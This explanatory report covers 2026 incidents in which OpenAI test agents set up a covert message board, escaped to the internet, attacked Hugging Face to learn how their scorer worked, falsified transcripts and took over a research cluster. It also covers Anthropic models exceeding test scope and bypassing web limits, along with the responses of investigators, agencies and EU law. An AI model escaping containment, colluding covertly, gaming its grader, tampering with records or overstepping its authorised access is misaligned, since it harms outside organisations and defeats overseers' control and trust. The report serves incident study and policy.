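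OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents from several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model for internal use only. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately and without internet access, but they could all install software through a shared server. Some found ways to leave one another messages and reach the internet through that server.

About 1,200 agents used this improvised message board, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They posted more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days, and roughly 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Ninety-three per cent of the tasks they discussed were among the 198 that no model had solved.

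The agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data and credentials for the company's messaging platform. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in July that the agents had also used accounts on four other services. The agents then gained full control of a research cluster on OpenAI's own network. OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data or its products.

### Why the agents attacked Hugging Face

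In its first account, OpenAI described the models as "hyperfocused on finding a solution" and willing to steal the answers from Hugging Face. A month later, METR reached a somewhat different conclusion. Many agents already had the correct flags, worked out from public code. They expected the scoring program to read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way, so they looked for a way to fool it. METR thinks they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked.

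METR's explanation is more convincing because it accounts for agents that kept going after they had the answer. OpenAI later gave a similar account, though it still called looking up solutions a main cause. OpenAI's version of the scoring program never checked how an agent had got its flag, so the attack did not improve the agents' scores.

Some agents recognised that Hugging Face was outside their task. One described the attack in its written reasoning as "arguably unauthorized". Others refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data.

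OpenAI found that training had reinforced complicated forms of cheating and that its agents rarely gave up on a task. The test also lacked the protections in customers' versions. When OpenAI later repeated the test with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software, attacks on infrastructure became up to 100 times rarer or more.

OpenAI had a good reason to turn off the filters that block hacking, since the filters would have hidden what the models could do. It had much less reason to run the test without monitors that read the agents' reasoning and alert a person, because such monitors needn't interfere with the measurement until something goes wrong.

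### Two months of warnings

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| May 12 | An agent leaves a note for other agents during a training run |
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices message-board activity and forbidden internet access |
| July 4–5 | The agents' activity crashes the shared server, and OpenAI opens a security incident |
| July 8 | OpenAI has rebuilt the server; agents get back onto the internet and start a new message board |
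| July 11 | Agents run commands on Hugging Face's servers |
| July 16 | Hugging Face publicly discloses the intrusion |
| July 19 | A security alert leads OpenAI to investigate and begin stopping the tests |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion |
| July 21 | OpenAI publicly discloses its models' role |
| August 26 | OpenAI and METR publish their reports |

Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion on its systems. OpenAI's alert came eight days after the agents first ran commands there and three days after Hugging Face told the public about the intrusion. In late July, Hugging Face published a 23-page report, which Fortune (2026) described alongside a short update from OpenAI.

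OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. It already monitored much of its training this way, but not these tests.

Nobody acted on the late-May warning. One team had seen agents communicating and reaching the internet, but the leaders who handled the July 5 incident didn't know about the message board or understand how serious it was. They treated the problem as a damaged server, repaired the server and let the tests resume.

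OpenAI has since required monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. After the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI is also training models to stop when a task is broken or impossible. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, goes further and argues for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues.

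### Six days inside OpenAI

Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They studied about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where the report notes it. The report's limited scope matters more than these removals. The investigation covered events only up to July 13, so it left out the takeover of OpenAI's research cluster. It also left out the earlier incidents in training, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned repairs. The report is good evidence about what the agents did, but not about whether OpenAI has fixed the causes.

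METR also acknowledges that it worried about discouraging other developers from inviting investigators, and that this affected its judgement when drafting and redacting. It stands by its conclusions, but an investigator with a legal right of entry wouldn't have had to make this trade-off.

The records were another problem. The agents had researched ways to falsify their own transcripts, and METR found false entries in about 7 per cent of those it evaluated, all on a small scale. There was also far too much material for three people to read, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. A test of capable agents needs records that the agents can't change, just as the chatbot in the medicines example can't change a conversation once the pharmacist has saved it.

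METR wants future investigations to look for root causes as well, according to The Decoder. Investigators would examine whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's planned repairs would work. This could take weeks or months.

### Anthropic finds incidents of its own

Nine days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reported that its models, including Mythos 5, had gained unauthorised access to real systems during pre-release cybersecurity tests. A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access.

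Anthropic found three incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts, but it missed a fourth, from January. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first scan flagged. The wider search found no other cases as severe, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). This result is reassuring, but it depends on a Claude model recognising misconduct by other Claude models.

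The UK government's AI Security Institute had a similar problem in a hacking test of Mythos 5. It deliberately gave the model internet access, which was its standard practice at the time. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test's intended scope in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute published a report on August 4 and no longer enables internet access by default.

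Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) describes milder cases. Claude exploited a basic flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, bypassed restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its own web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House. The company considered the real-world impact minimal.

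Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic then suspended live web access for its internal evaluations. This is sensible, but tests on copied or invented websites may miss faults that appear only on real ones. Because customers use Claude on the live web, a permanent ban could leave them to discover some of those faults.

### Ten practices for the next incident

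In October, NIST, NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for incidents during the training and testing of AI agents. *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (gHale, 2026) says the guidance is especially relevant to models that are not yet on the market or have reduced safeguards. The table compares the practices with what happened at OpenAI.

| Stage | Practices | OpenAI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
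| Prepare | 1. Technical controls; 2. Readiness of the organisation and its staff | Separate agents shared a server through which they could communicate |
| Detect | 3. Monitoring for unexpected activity; 4. Checking and securing the monitors | Monitors of the agents' reasoning weren't running on the test |
| Respond | 5. Collecting, keeping and analysing evidence; 6. Reducing and shutting down the activity | Rebuilding the server wiped the first message board |
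| Recover | 7. Verifying and strengthening containment before resuming | Agents got back onto the internet the day OpenAI finished rebuilding the server |
| Report | 8. Coordinating with affected parties; 9. Notifying government; 10. Informing the public | OpenAI notified Hugging Face after making the connection on July 20, and went public on July 21 |

The agencies define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that compromise the operator's controls. A "near-miss" is an event that could foreseeably have led to a control incident. The internet access in late May was arguably a control incident, six weeks before anyone outside OpenAI was harmed. Classifying it as one might have alerted the people who could stop the tests. The agencies leave a common severity scale to future work but advise each organisation to set its own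 criteria in advance.

OpenAI's experience suggests that, to preserve evidence, staff should copy a compromised system before cleaning it and store the logs where the agents can't write to them. Wiping the message board removed the agents' means of communication for a while, but it also erased the clearest sign that they had been working together.

Containment was probably OpenAI's most damaging failure. Before resuming the tests, its security team blocked one known route and removed exposed credentials, but the agents soon found another route. The agencies advise developers to assume agents will frequently find and exploit flaws. They recommend single-use infrastructure, a strict list of permitted network connections, and a monitored gateway for any access the agents need.

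The agencies also recommend having both people and AI systems red-team the controls before relying on them. In this case, the red team attacks the test environment, not the model. An AI red-teamer might also break out, so the agencies would use one only where a breakout could not harm critical systems.

A company whose servers are under attack needs to be told at once, before the public, which can usually wait until a rough account is ready. The agencies also recommend a channel for outsiders to report incidents to a developer. This would have helped Hugging Face only if it had known whose agents were attacking it.

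Some of this guidance is unfinished. After a workshop with more than 400 participants, NIST listed evidence collection, information sharing and the division of responsibilities among its areas for further work (*Workshop on SI Incident Management*, 2026).

### Does the EU's research exemption cover these tests?

California sued OpenAI on November 16, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, as the Los Angeles Times reported. In Europe, officials first have to establish whether the AI Act applies to the tests.

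The EU's AI Office sent requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic after deciding that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient, according to Constantin. It asked about outside evaluation, how the companies monitor the use of their models, and security, including whether models run in environments they can't break out of. The Commission also wants to know whether the breaches affected organisations in the EU. Formal proceedings could open in December 2026 or slip to January, and could lead to fines, according to a Bloomberg report that Stanciuc summarises.

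The dispute centres on Article 2(8), which exempts research, testing and development of a model before its release. Some lawyers conclude that the Act does not cover these incidents because they happened during testing. This argument is strongest for OpenAI's internal research model, which carried out most of the attack and which the company never intended to release. Article 2(6) separately exempts models that a developer builds and uses solely for scientific research and development, though a company that sells AI may struggle to show that research was the model's only purpose.

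On the other reading, the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research, as people familiar with the European Commission's plans told Bloomberg. Article 55 supports this reading because it requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks from a model's development as well as from its release and use. If Article 2(8) excluded everything before release, the word "development" in Article 55 would have almost no effect. The Commission also expects providers to notify it as soon as they know that a model under development will be classed as having systemic risk, so at least one duty begins before release.

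Article 2(8) also has an exception for testing "in real world conditions", which remains under the Act. The agents reached real companies, but their accidental escape from a simulation fits this exception badly. The Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation.

*Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a memorandum from Apollo Research, had already set out arguments for and against applying the Act to models that companies use only internally. It identifies four ways to bring them under the Act and treats the research exemption as an especially complicated objection.

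The Commission may have an easier case over GPT-5.6 Sol, whose agents copied some private test data from Hugging Face into a public dataset. Article 2(8) exempts only activity before a model is on the market, and OpenAI had apparently released GPT-5.6 Sol by July, so the exemption would be hard to apply.

If the exemption covers all these tests, the Act will push developers to test dangerous models before release without regulating how safely they do it. Other laws, such as those on computer crime, will still apply. If the exemption doesn't cover them all, the Commission could fine companies over incidents they disclosed themselves. That might make other developers more careful with their test environments, but also slower to admit that something had escaped.
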